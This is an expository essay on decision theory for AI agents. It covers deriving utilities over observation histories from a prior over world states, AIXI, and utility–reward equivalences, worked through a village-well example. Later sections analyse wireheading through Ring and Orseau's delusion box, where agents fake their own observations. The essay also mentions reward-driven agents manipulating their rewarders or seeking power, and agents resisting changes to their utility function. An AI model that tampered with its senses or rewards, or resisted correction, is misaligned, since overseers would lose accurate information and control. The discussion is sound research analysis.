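# Defining an agent's utilities over observations when it only has a prior over world states

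## Why preferences about the world do not yet tell an agent what to do

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better. Under uncertainty, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. The outcomes are usually ways the world could turn out. A parent's utility may depend on whether a child abroad is happy, and a conservationist's on how many whales are alive in 2100, even if neither of them ever finds out.

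An agent can act only on what it observes, so if two situations look the same to it, it will treat them the same, even if their utilities are very different. The standard solution uses a prior, a set of probabilities assigned to possible worlds before the agent observes anything. Given a prior, the utility of each possible sequence of observations is the expected utility of the world given that the agent has observed exactly that sequence. The agent can then choose as if its preferences were about what it does and sees. This conversion is straightforward in simple cases, but in others it fails or conflicts with other things one might want from a rational agent.

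### What passes between agent and world

A world is a complete way things could be, including everything the agent does and observes and everything it never observes. A history is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far, and a complete history runs through the agent's last action and observation. A utility function over worlds, U, assigns each world a number, which may depend on things the agent can't observe. A policy maps each history to an action or to a probability for each action.

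U takes worlds as its input, and a policy takes histories. The essay *Utility versus Reward function* sets out that every world contains exactly one complete history. Worlds can therefore be grouped by their complete history. The agent does and sees exactly the same things in every world in a group, but U can still vary between those worlds. Apart from its prior, the agent's only information is its observations, so an agent that cares about worlds chooses from the same policies as one that cares only about what it observes.

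Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, split the traffic between the two sides into separate functions. In words:

```
policy:    history so far            →  action
world:     current state + action    →  next state
senses:    current state             →  observation, which joins the history
utility:   all the states in order   →  a number, which the agent never receives
```

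An agent receives information about the world only through its senses, so Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function U as external to both the agent and its environment. U defines the problem that the agent's designer has to solve, and an agent can score well on U without containing a copy of it.

A world in this sense includes the agent's own actions. This makes the prior slightly awkward to state, because an agent does not normally assign probabilities to its actions before choosing them. The usual solution is to put the prior on hypotheses about the state of the environment and how it would respond to each action. A hypothesis and a policy together then give the probability of each world.

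### A well that nobody will check

Suppose an agent looks after a village well and wants the water to be clean. Its utility is 1 if the water is clean and 0 if it is poisoned. The agent sees one test strip, which is right 90% of the time whether the water is clean or poisoned, and then either leaves the well alone or treats it. Treatment always makes the water clean but subtracts 0.3 from the agent's utility, leaving 0.7. The agent then moves away and hears nothing more from the village, so it never learns whether the well was poisoned.

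There are four complete histories, and each of them is compatible with two worlds:

| Complete history | U if the well was clean at the start | U if the well was poisoned at the start |
|---|---|---|
| strip shows "clean", agent leaves the well alone | 1 | 0 |
| strip shows "clean", agent treats the well | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| strip shows "poison", agent leaves the well alone | 1 | 0 |
| strip shows "poison", agent treats the well | 0.7 | 0.7 |

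The ideal rule would be to treat the well if it is poisoned and otherwise leave it alone. That rule is not a policy, because it depends on a fact that no history contains. Setting aside policies that randomize, the agent has four policies: always treat, never treat, do what the strip suggests, or do the opposite. U does not determine which is best. Never treating is better than always treating if the well was clean and worse if it was poisoned, and the table doesn't show which is more likely.

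U measures how good the state of the world is, not how well the agent fares. An agent that leaves a poisoned well behind and never finds out is no worse off itself, but the outcome still has lower utility because villagers drink the water.

### Wanting clean water, a clean reading, or a reward

Some preferences need no conversion into utilities over observations because they are about things the agent observes, which are already part of its history. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define a "goal-seeking" agent whose utility is 1 when its observations satisfy some test and 0 otherwise. The utility function in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) takes the agent's complete sequence of perceptions as its input.

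Wanting a clean reading is different from wanting clean water, however. Suppose the agent that keeps the well wanted the strip to show "clean", and treating the well still reduced its utility by 0.3. The agent sees the reading before it chooses, so treatment could not change the reading, and the agent would never treat the well. If it could run another test afterwards, it would have a reason to act, but any other way of getting a clean reading would satisfy it as well as cleaning the water would.

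A preference can also be about a reward, a number that arrives with the observation at each step and whose total the agent tries to maximize. For example, a villager might give the agent a point for each day she believes the water is good. The agent doesn't need to know in advance what earns a point, which helps when good results are easier to reward than to define. But the villager can reward only what she can detect, so she can't reward the absence of the poison if nobody would ever find out about it.

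### AIXI and its reward

AIXI, the best-known formal model of an ideal agent, is designed to maximize the total reward it receives over its lifetime. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes a cycle in which the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an ordinary observation and a reward. Hutter points out that without the reward, agent and environment are symmetrical, since each turns the other's output into its own. He breaks the symmetry on purpose because people will eventually be the agent's environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

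If the agent knew its environment, it could in principle predict the result of every policy and choose the best. Because it does not, it needs expected values and conditional probabilities. An expected value is an average weighted by probabilities. For example, a fair die that pays its face value in coins has an expected value of 3.5. A conditional probability is a probability revised in light of an observation. To calculate it, the agent removes the possibilities that contradict the observation and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. If the agent learns that the die landed on an even number, the probabilities of 2, 4 and 6 each rise from 1/6 to 1/3 (1/6 divided by 1/2, the earlier probability of an even number), and the expected payment rises from 3.5 to 4.

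AIXI does the same with computer programs in place of the faces of a die. Any program that might be producing the agent's inputs gets a prior weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so every additional bit halves the weight. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and it is a way of making simple hypotheses more probable than complicated ones. After each input the agent strikes out the programs that would have produced something else in response to its actions. It then takes the first step of the policy p for which this total is largest:

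Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

The sum runs over the remaining programs q, and V(p, q) is the reward p would collect from q between now and the end of the agent's lifetime. Hutter leaves out the scaling up because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change which is largest. No computer can fully carry out the procedure, so AIXI is better read as a definition of ideal behaviour than as a design for a machine.

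AIXI is "ideal" only in a narrow sense. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. Its performance therefore depends heavily on the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard, but also recounts a result of Leike and Hutter that shows a limitation. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent starts with a strong belief that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring it zero reward forever. With such a prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally in its actual environment.

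*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) reduces the agent's choice rule to what is in effect a table, with a row for each policy, a column for each environment, and each cell holding the policy's total reward in that environment. The agent weights each column by the environment's probability, sums each row and picks the policy with the highest total. The same calculation works when the cells hold utilities instead of rewards. Russell and Subramanian fill them with the utilities of sequences of states, even though the agent may never see most of those states.

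Partway through its life, an agent that runs on rewards can add up the past rewards in its history, but the keeper of the well may go through its entire history and still not know how successful it has been.

### Why later authors wanted more than a reward

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) widen Hutter's AIXI model, which represents only agents that maximize an external reward signal. They argue that decision theory should admit as wide a class of utility functions as possible. They also worry that AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power, even at the expense of its creators, whatever form of reward they chose. Hutter had already remarked in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. Wyeth and Hutter would prefer the utility function to be a separate part of the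 agent that the user can specify, and they cite earlier proposals along these lines by Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau.

In the well example, a reward signal cannot replace the conversion of preferences about the world into utilities over observations. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by reward, would doubt that this conversion is needed. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which Wyeth and Hutter quote, holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a received numerical signal. But whoever sends the signal would have to know about the poison, and nobody does. The agent could compute a signal from its own estimate of whether the water is clean. That signal would be a product of the conversion, because the agent would need a prior to make the estimate and would have to know beforehand that the signal should track clean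 water.

Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions take a whole history as input, including actions. A history contains much more than a reward, but it is still not a world state. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from an example closer to the case of the well. He cannot see his dogs as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he cannot hear them. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he uses his mental model of the house to judge that it is reasonably good.

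### What the conversion needs

To derive a utility for each history from U, the agent needs a prior over worlds. It also needs a rule for what it would observe in each world, given its actions, because otherwise no observation could be evidence for or against any world. And U must be defined for every world the prior admits.

Hibbard observes that designers who know the environment completely, as in chess, can define the utility function U directly in terms of it, while designers who know nothing about the environment cannot define U on a model of it. He places the physical world between these cases. There, designers have to start with descriptions, for instance of people or their health, and the agent has to find something in its learned model that matches them. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps looking.

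The well example is small enough to avoid that problem. The table gives U for every world, and the strip's 90% accuracy gives the rule for what the agent would see. The example still lacks a prior, which is how likely the agent thought, before looking at the strip, that the well was poisoned.

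## Taking the expectation: from worlds to histories

Suppose the agent that looks after the well starts with a probability of 0.6 that the water is clean, perhaps because six in ten wells in the district are clean. With the strip's 90% accuracy, this prior fixes how likely each combination of well and reading is before the agent looks:

| | strip shows "clean" | strip shows "poison" |
|---|---|---|
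| well is clean | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| well is poisoned | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| total | 0.58 | 0.42 |

If the strip shows "clean", only the middle column is still possible. A clean well accounts for 0.54 of its 0.58, so the probability that the water is clean rises to 0.931. U is 1 for clean water and 0 for poisoned, so 0.931 is also the expected utility of the history in which the agent sees "clean" and leaves the well alone. If the strip shows "poison", leaving the well alone has an expected utility of 0.06/0.42, or 0.143. Both histories that end in treatment are still worth 0.7. The agent should therefore leave the well alone if the strip shows "clean" and treat it if the strip shows "poison".

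### The formula and its proof

In general, the utility of a complete history h is the average utility of the worlds that contain it, weighted by their probability given h:

E[U | h] = Σ P(w | h) · U(w)

The sum runs over the worlds w that contain h. An agent that ranks policies by the expected value of this number ranks them exactly as it would by the expected value of U itself. To prove this, one only has to group the worlds by history. For any given policy:

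```
expected U
  = Σ over worlds w      P(w) · U(w)
  = Σ over histories h   Σ over worlds w containing h   P(w) · U(w)
  = Σ over histories h   P(h) · Σ over worlds w containing h   P(w | h) · U(w)
  = Σ over histories h   P(h) · E[U | h]
```

The second line counts every world once because each world contains exactly one complete history. The third line replaces P(w) with P(h) · P(w | h), by the definition of conditional probability. The result is the law of total expectation. The overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. With infinitely many worlds, integrals replace the sums, and the proof still works as long as the expectation exists, as it does for any bounded U under an ordinary probability distribution.

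In the well example, summing over histories gives following the strip an expected utility of 0.58 × 0.931 + 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.834. Summing over worlds gives the same result, 0.54 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.7 = 0.834. Always treating is worth 0.7, never treating 0.6, and doing the opposite of what the strip suggests 0.466. Treating the well only if it is poisoned would be worth 0.88, but no policy can follow that rule.

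The conversion cannot be reversed, because many different utility functions over worlds lead to the same utilities over histories. U can vary a great deal among the worlds that share a history h, but E[U | h] gives only its average over those worlds.

### Why the policy drops out

The proof leaves open whether the probability of a world given a history depends on the agent's policy. If it does, the same history would have different utilities for agents with different policies.

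In the well example this doesn't happen. Suppose that after a "clean" reading the agent tosses a coin and leaves the well alone only on heads. This halves the joint probability of the history in which it sees "clean" and leaves the well alone with a clean well (from 0.54 to 0.27) and with a poisoned one (from 0.04 to 0.02). The probability of clean water given that history is therefore 0.27/0.29, which is still 0.931.

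The general argument relies on a factorization that Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use to set up their model. Take a hypothesis μ about the environment. The probability of a history under μ is a product of two sets of factors: the probability that the policy chooses each action given the history up to then, and the probability that the environment returns each observation given the history and the action. Write A for the product of the action probabilities and O(μ) for the product of the observation probabilities. Bayes' rule then gives

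P(μ | h) = P(μ) · A · O(μ) / Σ P(ν) · A · O(ν)

where the sum runs over all hypotheses ν. The policy sees the history and not the environment, so A is the same for every hypothesis and cancels. The hypothesis and the history together settle everything about the world except what chance leaves open, and that doesn't depend on the policy either.

If the policy would never produce h, A is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this by treating the list of actions in h as a policy that takes those actions whatever happens. Every history the environment allows then has a utility, including those the agent's actual policy would never reach.

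All of this assumes that the world responds only to the actions the agent actually takes. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) formalizes part of this assumption as the condition that an environment is "chronological", meaning that what the agent perceives at any time doesn't depend on actions it takes later. The environment's responses also must not depend on what the agent would have done if it had seen something else. Suppose an enemy of the village poisons wells only where he knows the keeper trusts clean strips. The chance of poison then depends on the whole policy, and the cancellation fails.

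Only complete histories have a utility that is independent of the policy. An incomplete history has an expected utility only given a policy for the remaining steps. After a "clean" reading and before the action, for example, the expected utility is 0.931 if the agent will leave the well alone and 0.7 if it will treat the well.

### The same reading under another prior

If only two wells in ten are clean, a "clean" reading is much less reassuring. The strip shows "clean" with probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so a well with that reading is clean with probability 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.692. That is slightly below the 0.7 that treatment guarantees, so the agent treats the well despite the reading.

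U has not changed, but the utility of the history in which the agent sees "clean" and leaves the well alone has fallen from 0.931 to 0.692. The utility of an observation therefore depends on both U and the prior.

Anyone who writes down utilities for histories directly is also building in a prior. Suppose a designer enters 0.931 in the agent's table as the utility of leaving a well alone after a "clean" strip, then sends the agent to a district where only one well in twenty is clean. A "clean" strip there means only a 32% chance of clean water. The agent will still use 0.931, so it will leave alone the wells that pass the test, even though most of them are poisoned.

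### What the strip is worth

Without the strip, the agent would have to choose one action for all cases. With the original prior of 0.6, it would treat the well and get a utility of 0.7. With the strip, it expects 0.834. The difference of 0.134 is the value of information, the most utility the agent should give up to see the strip before it acts.

The table below splits the expected utility of each action into the part that comes from "clean" readings and the part that comes from "poison" readings:

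| | strip shows "clean" | strip shows "poison" | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the well alone | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.600 |
| treat the well | 0.406 | 0.294 | 0.700 |
| better action for each reading | 0.540 | 0.294 | 0.834 |

An agent without the strip has to choose one of the first two rows. An agent with the strip can take the larger number from each column, and the sum of those can't be less than the sum of either row. This is the core of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If looking doesn't itself reduce utility, looking before choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away.

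Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if every probability is relative to some evidence and so equally correct. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces both the puzzle and its solution further back. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and L. J. Savage proved one in 1954. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published her version in 1931. In her example, a card lies face down, and the chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. Then someone notices a mark on its back and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, so the chance becomes 1/5. Both probabilities are right relative to their evidence, but Hosiasson showed that over a series of bets the expected gains are at least as large for someone who bets with more information.

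The gain is zero if one action is best whatever the agent observes. This happens with the prior of 0.2, where treatment is better after either reading. The strip still changes the probability of clean water from 0.2 to either 0.69 or 0.03, but it can't change what the agent does. The strip has some value for priors between about 0.21 and 0.95. Its value peaks at 0.168 for a prior of 0.7, where the agent would be indifferent between its two actions without the strip.

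Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, think that Good's theorem may be false in general. They would instead advise you to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and to look first only when looking is a way to do that. In the well example, their advice leads to the same choice as Good's.

Looking can change what the agent cares about. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who must choose between a crime novel and a biography and could first read a summary of the novel's plot. The summary is free, but it would spoil the novel, so the reader does better without it. The conversion handles this case because reading the summary is an action in the history, and U is lower in worlds where the reader knows the ending in advance. Good's assumption that an act has the same value in a given state whether or not the agent has looked fails here.

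Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, which the well example leaves out, such as a strip that the agent sees only in bad light. But Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem does not generalize to agents with imprecise beliefs, who have no single prior with which to take the average.

### Why the agent should not paint the strip

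Suppose the agent could paint the strip before reading it, so that it always shows "clean". An agent that wanted a clean reading would do this, but one that wants clean water would not, because a painted strip shows "clean" even over a poisoned well and so leaves the probability of clean water at 0.6. The agent's best option would then be to treat the well, for a utility of 0.7. Painting the strip would therefore lower its expected utility by 0.134, the value of a reading from an unpainted strip. The utility of a "clean" reading depends on the whole history, including whether the agent painted the strip.

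Armstrong and colleagues study the same difference in agents that learn what to value while they act. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Being a banker brings a reward of 10, and being a doctor a reward of 1. If a fact about the world already determines which career is right, and both parents know it, the child can only learn the answer, and it doesn't matter which parent it asks. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process "uninfluenceable". But if the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child adopts whichever answer it hears as its goal, it does best to ask its mother, and in effect it chooses its own goal.

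Utilities derived from U through a prior are uninfluenceable. Each hypothesis about the environment fixes how good every history would be, and the agent uses observations only to learn which hypothesis is likely to be true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that in such cases the agent's expectation of what it will end up valuing does not depend on its policy.

### Splitting a history's utility into rewards

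E[U | h] assigns a value to a complete history, but reinforcement learning agents receive a reward at every step. In *Utility versus reward function partial equivalence* (2018), Stuart Armstrong proved four theorems about when one can replace the other. His reward functions can depend on the whole history so far.

The first two theorems are about agents that take a fixed number of steps. Rewards can be turned into a utility function by setting each world's utility to the sum of the rewards along its history. An agent partway through its steps has already received some of those rewards, but its later choices can't change them, so maximizing the total reward and maximizing the remaining reward lead to the same policies.

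The other direction requires a reference policy, which can be any policy at all. At each point in the history, calculate the expected utility if the agent followed the reference policy from then on. The first reward is the first of these values, and every later reward is the change from one value to the next. Two different reference policies give these rewards in the well example:

| Event | Reward if the reference policy is never to treat | Reward if it is always to treat |
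|---|---|---|
| strip shows "clean" | 0.931 | 0.7 |
| then the agent leaves the well alone | 0 | 0.231 |
| or the agent treats it | −0.231 | 0 |
| strip shows "poison" | 0.143 | 0.7 |
| then the agent leaves the well alone | 0 | −0.557 |
| or the agent treats it | 0.557 | 0 |

The rewards in the two columns differ, but every complete history has the same total in both. For example, if the strip shows "clean" and the agent leaves the well alone, the total is 0.931 either way. Adding up the changes cancels the intermediate values and leaves only the last one. The reference policy has nothing left to do at the end of a complete history, so the last value is E[U | h]. The agent still has to calculate these rewards from U and its prior, so they do not replace the conversion.

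### Histories without an end

If the agent might act forever, the sum of its rewards can be infinite. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step i by γ^(i−1), where γ is between 0 and 1. Armstrong's third theorem is that any bounded reward function with discounting corresponds to a bounded utility function, which gives each world the discounted sum of its rewards. For example, if no reward is larger than 1 and γ is 0.9, no world has a utility above 10.

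The fourth theorem goes from utilities to rewards, and it requires that the agent's future choices eventually stop mattering much. For histories of length m, the choice of policy from then on must change expected utility by at most f(m), where f(m) shrinks to zero as m grows. Armstrong says such a utility function "asymptotically ignores the future".

The recipe for the rewards is nearly the same as before. The reward at step m is the change in expected utility divided by γ^(m−1), to make up for the discounting. (Armstrong's essay divides by γ^m at every step but the first, which gives the first reward the wrong weight relative to the others.) The discounted rewards up to any step then add up to the current expected utility under the reference policy. If the future matters less and less, this sum approaches the expected utility under the agent's actual policy.

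Armstrong's counterexample has two actions, a and b. U is 1 if the agent always takes a and 0 if it ever takes b. If the reference policy is "always b", expected utility is zero at every point, so every reward is zero and the rewards give the agent no reason to choose a, even though always taking a has a utility of 1. The condition fails because after a million steps of a, taking b once still makes the utility 0, while taking a forever makes it 1.

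With "always a" as the reference policy, the recipe does work, but it produces penalties that grow without limit. The guard gets 1 for taking a at the first step and nothing for continuing, and if it first takes b at a later step m, it gets a penalty of 1/γ^(m−1). With γ at 0.9, the penalty for first opening the gate at step 100 is about 34,000.

No bounded rewards with a fixed discount can reproduce this utility function. U is 0 for the policies that first open the gate at step 10, step 100, step 1,000 and so on, so they would all need the same total reward, and "always a" would need a higher one. But the policy that opens the gate at step 1,000 collects the same rewards as "always a" for 999 steps, and discounting makes the later rewards add very little to either total. The later the guard opens the gate, the closer its total comes to that of "always a", so there can't be a fixed gap between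 them.

Even a utility function that meets Armstrong's condition can require unbounded rewards. Suppose the agent's utility U is the sum of 0.9^i over all the steps i at which it takes a, which never exceeds 9. If γ is 0.5 and the reference policy is "always b", the reward for taking a at step 20 is about 64,000. In general, the rewards grow without limit if the weights in U shrink more slowly than the discount (Armstrong's essay reverses this inequality).

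Wyeth and Hutter impose a similar condition, continuity, when they replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function over histories. A utility function is continuous if, for every infinite history, the best and worst utilities still possible after its first n steps both approach the utility of that history as n grows. When there are finitely many actions and observations, a continuous utility function also asymptotically ignores the future.

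Wyeth and Hutter need continuity to guarantee that a best policy exists. They give an example in which none does. The agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, so it should take the action at some point, but it would always do better to wait one more step. A best policy can still exist without continuity. The guard's utility function is also discontinuous, but it has a best policy, which is to keep the gate shut.

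### When the latest step is enough

In practice, rewards usually depend on the latest step, not the whole history. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly when such rewards are sufficient. They start from preferences over histories, and over gambles between histories, that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. If any reward function is allowed, representing these preferences is trivial, because the reward can be the change in utility at each step, as in Armstrong's recipe. But the agent or whoever rewards it may then have to remember the whole history.

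For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need one more axiom. Take two histories, and put the same step t in front of both. The difference in utility between them may shrink, but only by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends on t and not on the histories. They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom together with the standard ones exactly when the utility of step t followed by history h has the form

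u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for step t.

The keeper of the well violates this axiom if it reads the strip on one day and acts on the next. Leaving the well alone is 0.231 better than treating it after a "clean" reading, but 0.557 worse after a "poison" reading. Putting a reading before the two actions therefore reverses which one is better, and multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do that. So the reward for leaving the well alone has to depend on yesterday's strip.

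One way around this is to include the current probability of clean water in what the agent observes each day, so that the latest step contains all the information needed to compute the reward. Bowling and colleagues also allow the rewards to come from a designer who observes more than the agent does, though no one in the well example does.

Armstrong warns that his equivalences hold only for agents that calculate expected utilities exactly. For finite histories, this is stricter than the rewards require. A mistake in an intermediate value raises one reward and lowers the next by the same amount, so it cancels as long as the agent doesn't revise the value in between, but a mistake in the final value does not cancel.

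Armstrong thinks utility functions are most useful when people know which outcomes would be ideal, and rewards are most useful when they know the best local moves. The villagers know they want clean water, but the keeper's best move after a "clean" reading depends on how many wells in the district are poisoned.

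## Valuing hidden states through a learned model

The keeper of the well started with a complete list of worlds and knew how accurate the strip was. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to learn these things. It starts with many hypotheses about how its surroundings work, and the facts that U depends on are hidden states inside those hypotheses. To calculate E[U | h], it has to use its history to work out which hypotheses are probable and what they imply about the hidden states. It also has to find the state its designer cared about in a hypothesis that no human wrote.

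### From a history to its hidden states

Hibbard constructs a utility function for such an agent in three steps. The agent first looks for the computer program q that best explains its history h, which is the program with the highest value of

P(h | q) · 2^(−ℓ(q))

P(h | q) is the probability that q would return the observations in h in response to the actions in h, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The programs can make random choices, so this probability is often well below 1. The agent then works out how probable each sequence z of the program's hidden states is, given h. Finally, it applies U to each sequence and takes the average:

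u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · U(h, z)

This is conditional expected utility again, but calculated inside a single hypothesis.

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calculates P(h | q) for a very short history. The agent takes action a and sees 1, takes a again and sees 0, then takes b and sees 1. One program works like a biased coin. Whatever the agent does, it returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it produces this history with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Another program has two hidden states, s0 and s1, and starts in s0. It can produce the history by two routes:

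| Route through the hidden states | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0, s0, s0, s1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.024 |
| s0, s1, s0, s1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.200 |

The products sum to 0.224, so the two-state program fits the history better than the coin. But if the two-state program is one bit longer, it has half the coin's weight. Its score then falls to 0.112, against 0.128 for the coin, and the agent adopts the coin. The agent would need a longer history for the better fit to make up for the extra length.

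Suppose U is 1 if the environment was in s1 after the first step and 0 otherwise. The history has a utility of 0.200/0.224, or 0.893, under the two-state program. Its utility is undefined under the coin program, because that program has no hidden states for U to apply to.

Hibbard's designers therefore write U as a description that the agent matches to its model after a period of learning. In one of his examples, the agent sees two true-or-false signals and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the variable it can't see. The signals repeat a cycle of seven pairs, apart from occasional random disruptions. In this cycle, (true, false) is followed by (false, false) at one point and by (true, true) at another, so something the agent doesn't see must keep track of the position in the cycle. The shortest program that explains this pattern has exactly one unseen variable, so the description identifies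 it. If the program had two unseen variables, the description would be ambiguous.

### One program or all of them

Using a single program keeps the calculation finite. For any history, there is a program that lists the observations in order. If it is n bits long, it scores 2^(−n). No longer program can score higher, because P(h | q) is never above 1, so the agent only has to search programs of up to n bits. Hibbard limits his programs to a fixed amount of memory and to loops that end, so the agent can score each one in finite time. The search time grows exponentially with the length of the history, which makes the method impractical. An average over all programs has infinitely many terms, so the agent can only approximate it, although Hibbard notes that it can do so to any precision.

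Using a single program can lead to worse choices. Suppose the keeper of the well doesn't know whether the well is in a healthy district, where six wells in ten are clean, or a bad one, where only one in twenty is. After a "clean" reading, leaving the well alone is worth 0.931 in the healthy district and 0.321 in the bad one. If the keeper gives the healthy district a probability of 0.55 after the reading, the expected value of leaving the well alone is 0.55 × 0.931 + 0.45 × 0.321 = 0.657, which is less than the 0.7 from treating it. A keeper who considers only the most probable hypothesis calculates 0.931 instead and leaves the well alone.

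If the agent that averages could ask a villager which district it is in, the answer would raise its expected utility from 0.7 to 0.55 × 0.931 + 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.827, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.127 for the answer. The answer is worth nothing to the agent with one hypothesis, because that agent already assumes it is in the healthy district. Hibbard avoids this problem with a separate utility function that makes the agent learn about its environment until some late step M, when it switches to the utility function its designers care about.

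Hibbard shows that more data does not always lead to the right program, because an unlucky early history can permanently favour a wrong one if the environment later leaves its early states for good. He also shows that this doesn't happen with programs that settle into a single set of states and can move between all of them forever. Within that class, the most probable program behaves very much like the true one, given a long enough history.

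But "behaves" refers to the observations a program produces. If two programs produce the same observations but different hidden states, the agent adopts the shorter one. This does no harm if the agent only wants to predict its observations. If it cares about poison that no observation will ever reveal, whether it believes the poison is there may depend on which program is shorter. An agent that averages over programs keeps both, weighted by the prior, but its observations can't show which is right either.

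When an agent switches from one program to another as its model, its utility function changes too. Hibbard warns that an agent that judges the future by its current utility function might want to prevent such changes, and he proposes other agent designs to avoid this. An agent that averages over all hypotheses with a fixed U has no such motive, because its current expectation is the average of the expectations it might have after learning more.

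Averaging requires U to have a value in every hypothesis, including those like the coin program, where the designer's description matches nothing. An agent that leaves those hypotheses out of the average acts as if they were impossible. If it gives them a utility of 0 instead, it treats them as equally bad as a poisoned well.

### Agents that can choose what they see

The painted strip from the previous section separates agents that value observations from agents that value hidden states. An agent that gets 1 for a "clean" reading and 0 for a "poison" reading gains by painting, while an agent that uses E[U | h] loses by it:

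| What the agent values | Honest strip | Painted strip |
|---|---|---|
| a "clean" reading | 0.58 | 1 |
| clean water, less the cost of treatment | 0.834 | 0.7 |

Ring and Orseau study a general version of the paint, which they call a delusion box. It sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. As part of each action, the agent sends the box a program that can turn whatever the environment returns into any other observation. They ask which of four kinds of agent would use it.

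An agent that maximizes reward would program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward per step it could earn without using the box. Trying to use the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most p · r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. Trying to use it is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If the agent could earn 0.8 per step without the box, that threshold is 83%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for p to exceed the threshold.

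A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a test on its observations, would use the box to pass the test sooner. The value of success halves with every step of delay, so if the box can show a passing sequence in three steps and real work would take five, the agent uses the box once it thinks the box has more than a 1/4 chance of working. An agent that wants to predict its observations would use the box to make them predictable. Both agents would stop observing the real environment, whereas the reward-maximizing agent can fake only the reward and still observe everything else.

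The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which prefers histories it considered improbable. The box can only show what the agent programs it to show, so using it all the time would teach the agent nothing about the environment behind it. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present all four results as arguments, not proofs.

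Hibbard accepts these results and points out that they don't cover utility functions based on a model. In another of his examples, the agent gets a utility of 1 for correctly predicting a variable that keeps its value for three steps out of four and takes a random value on the fourth. The agent can override its own reading of this variable. When it does so for a step or two and then stops, the reading goes back to its earlier value. Something other than the reading must have kept that value in the meantime, so the agent learns that the variable and the reading are distinct.

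Hibbard's description of what the agent should predict matches the variable itself rather than the sensor's reading of it. While the agent observes without altering the reading, it is right 87.5% of the time, because three predictions in four are certain and the fourth is a coin toss. If it permanently overrides the reading, it will eventually be right only half the time, so it leaves the sensor alone.

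Hibbard proves that the agent would not change its own utility function so that it valued the false reading, provided that it changes itself only for a strict improvement, that its discount rate is constant and that the environment can't read or alter its program. The agent would judge the change by its current utility function, under which the new policy can't do better than the best policy it already has.

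### What the protection depends on

An agent that uses E[U | h] protects its senses only to the extent that it needs the information they provide. With a prior of 0.2, for example, the strip has no value to the keeper, so the agent loses nothing by painting it. Hibbard makes the same point about a deterministic environment. Once the agent has learned an accurate model, it can predict everything without observing it, so it no longer has a reason to avoid false observations.

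The agent also has to understand what tampering does. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. In Hibbard's view, an inaccurate model leads to serious failures much simpler than self-delusion.

A wrong model can also lead to tampering. Suppose the agent isn't sure whether the liquid in a bottle is paint or a disinfectant, either of which would turn the strip to "clean". It gives a probability of 0.7 to disinfectant, in which case dipping the coated strip into the well makes the water clean. Coating the strip and then leaving the well alone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, compared with 0.834 for using an uncoated strip, so the agent coats the strip. If the liquid was paint, the well has only a 0.6 chance of being clean,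 and the agent will never discover its mistake, because the strip shows "clean" in both cases.

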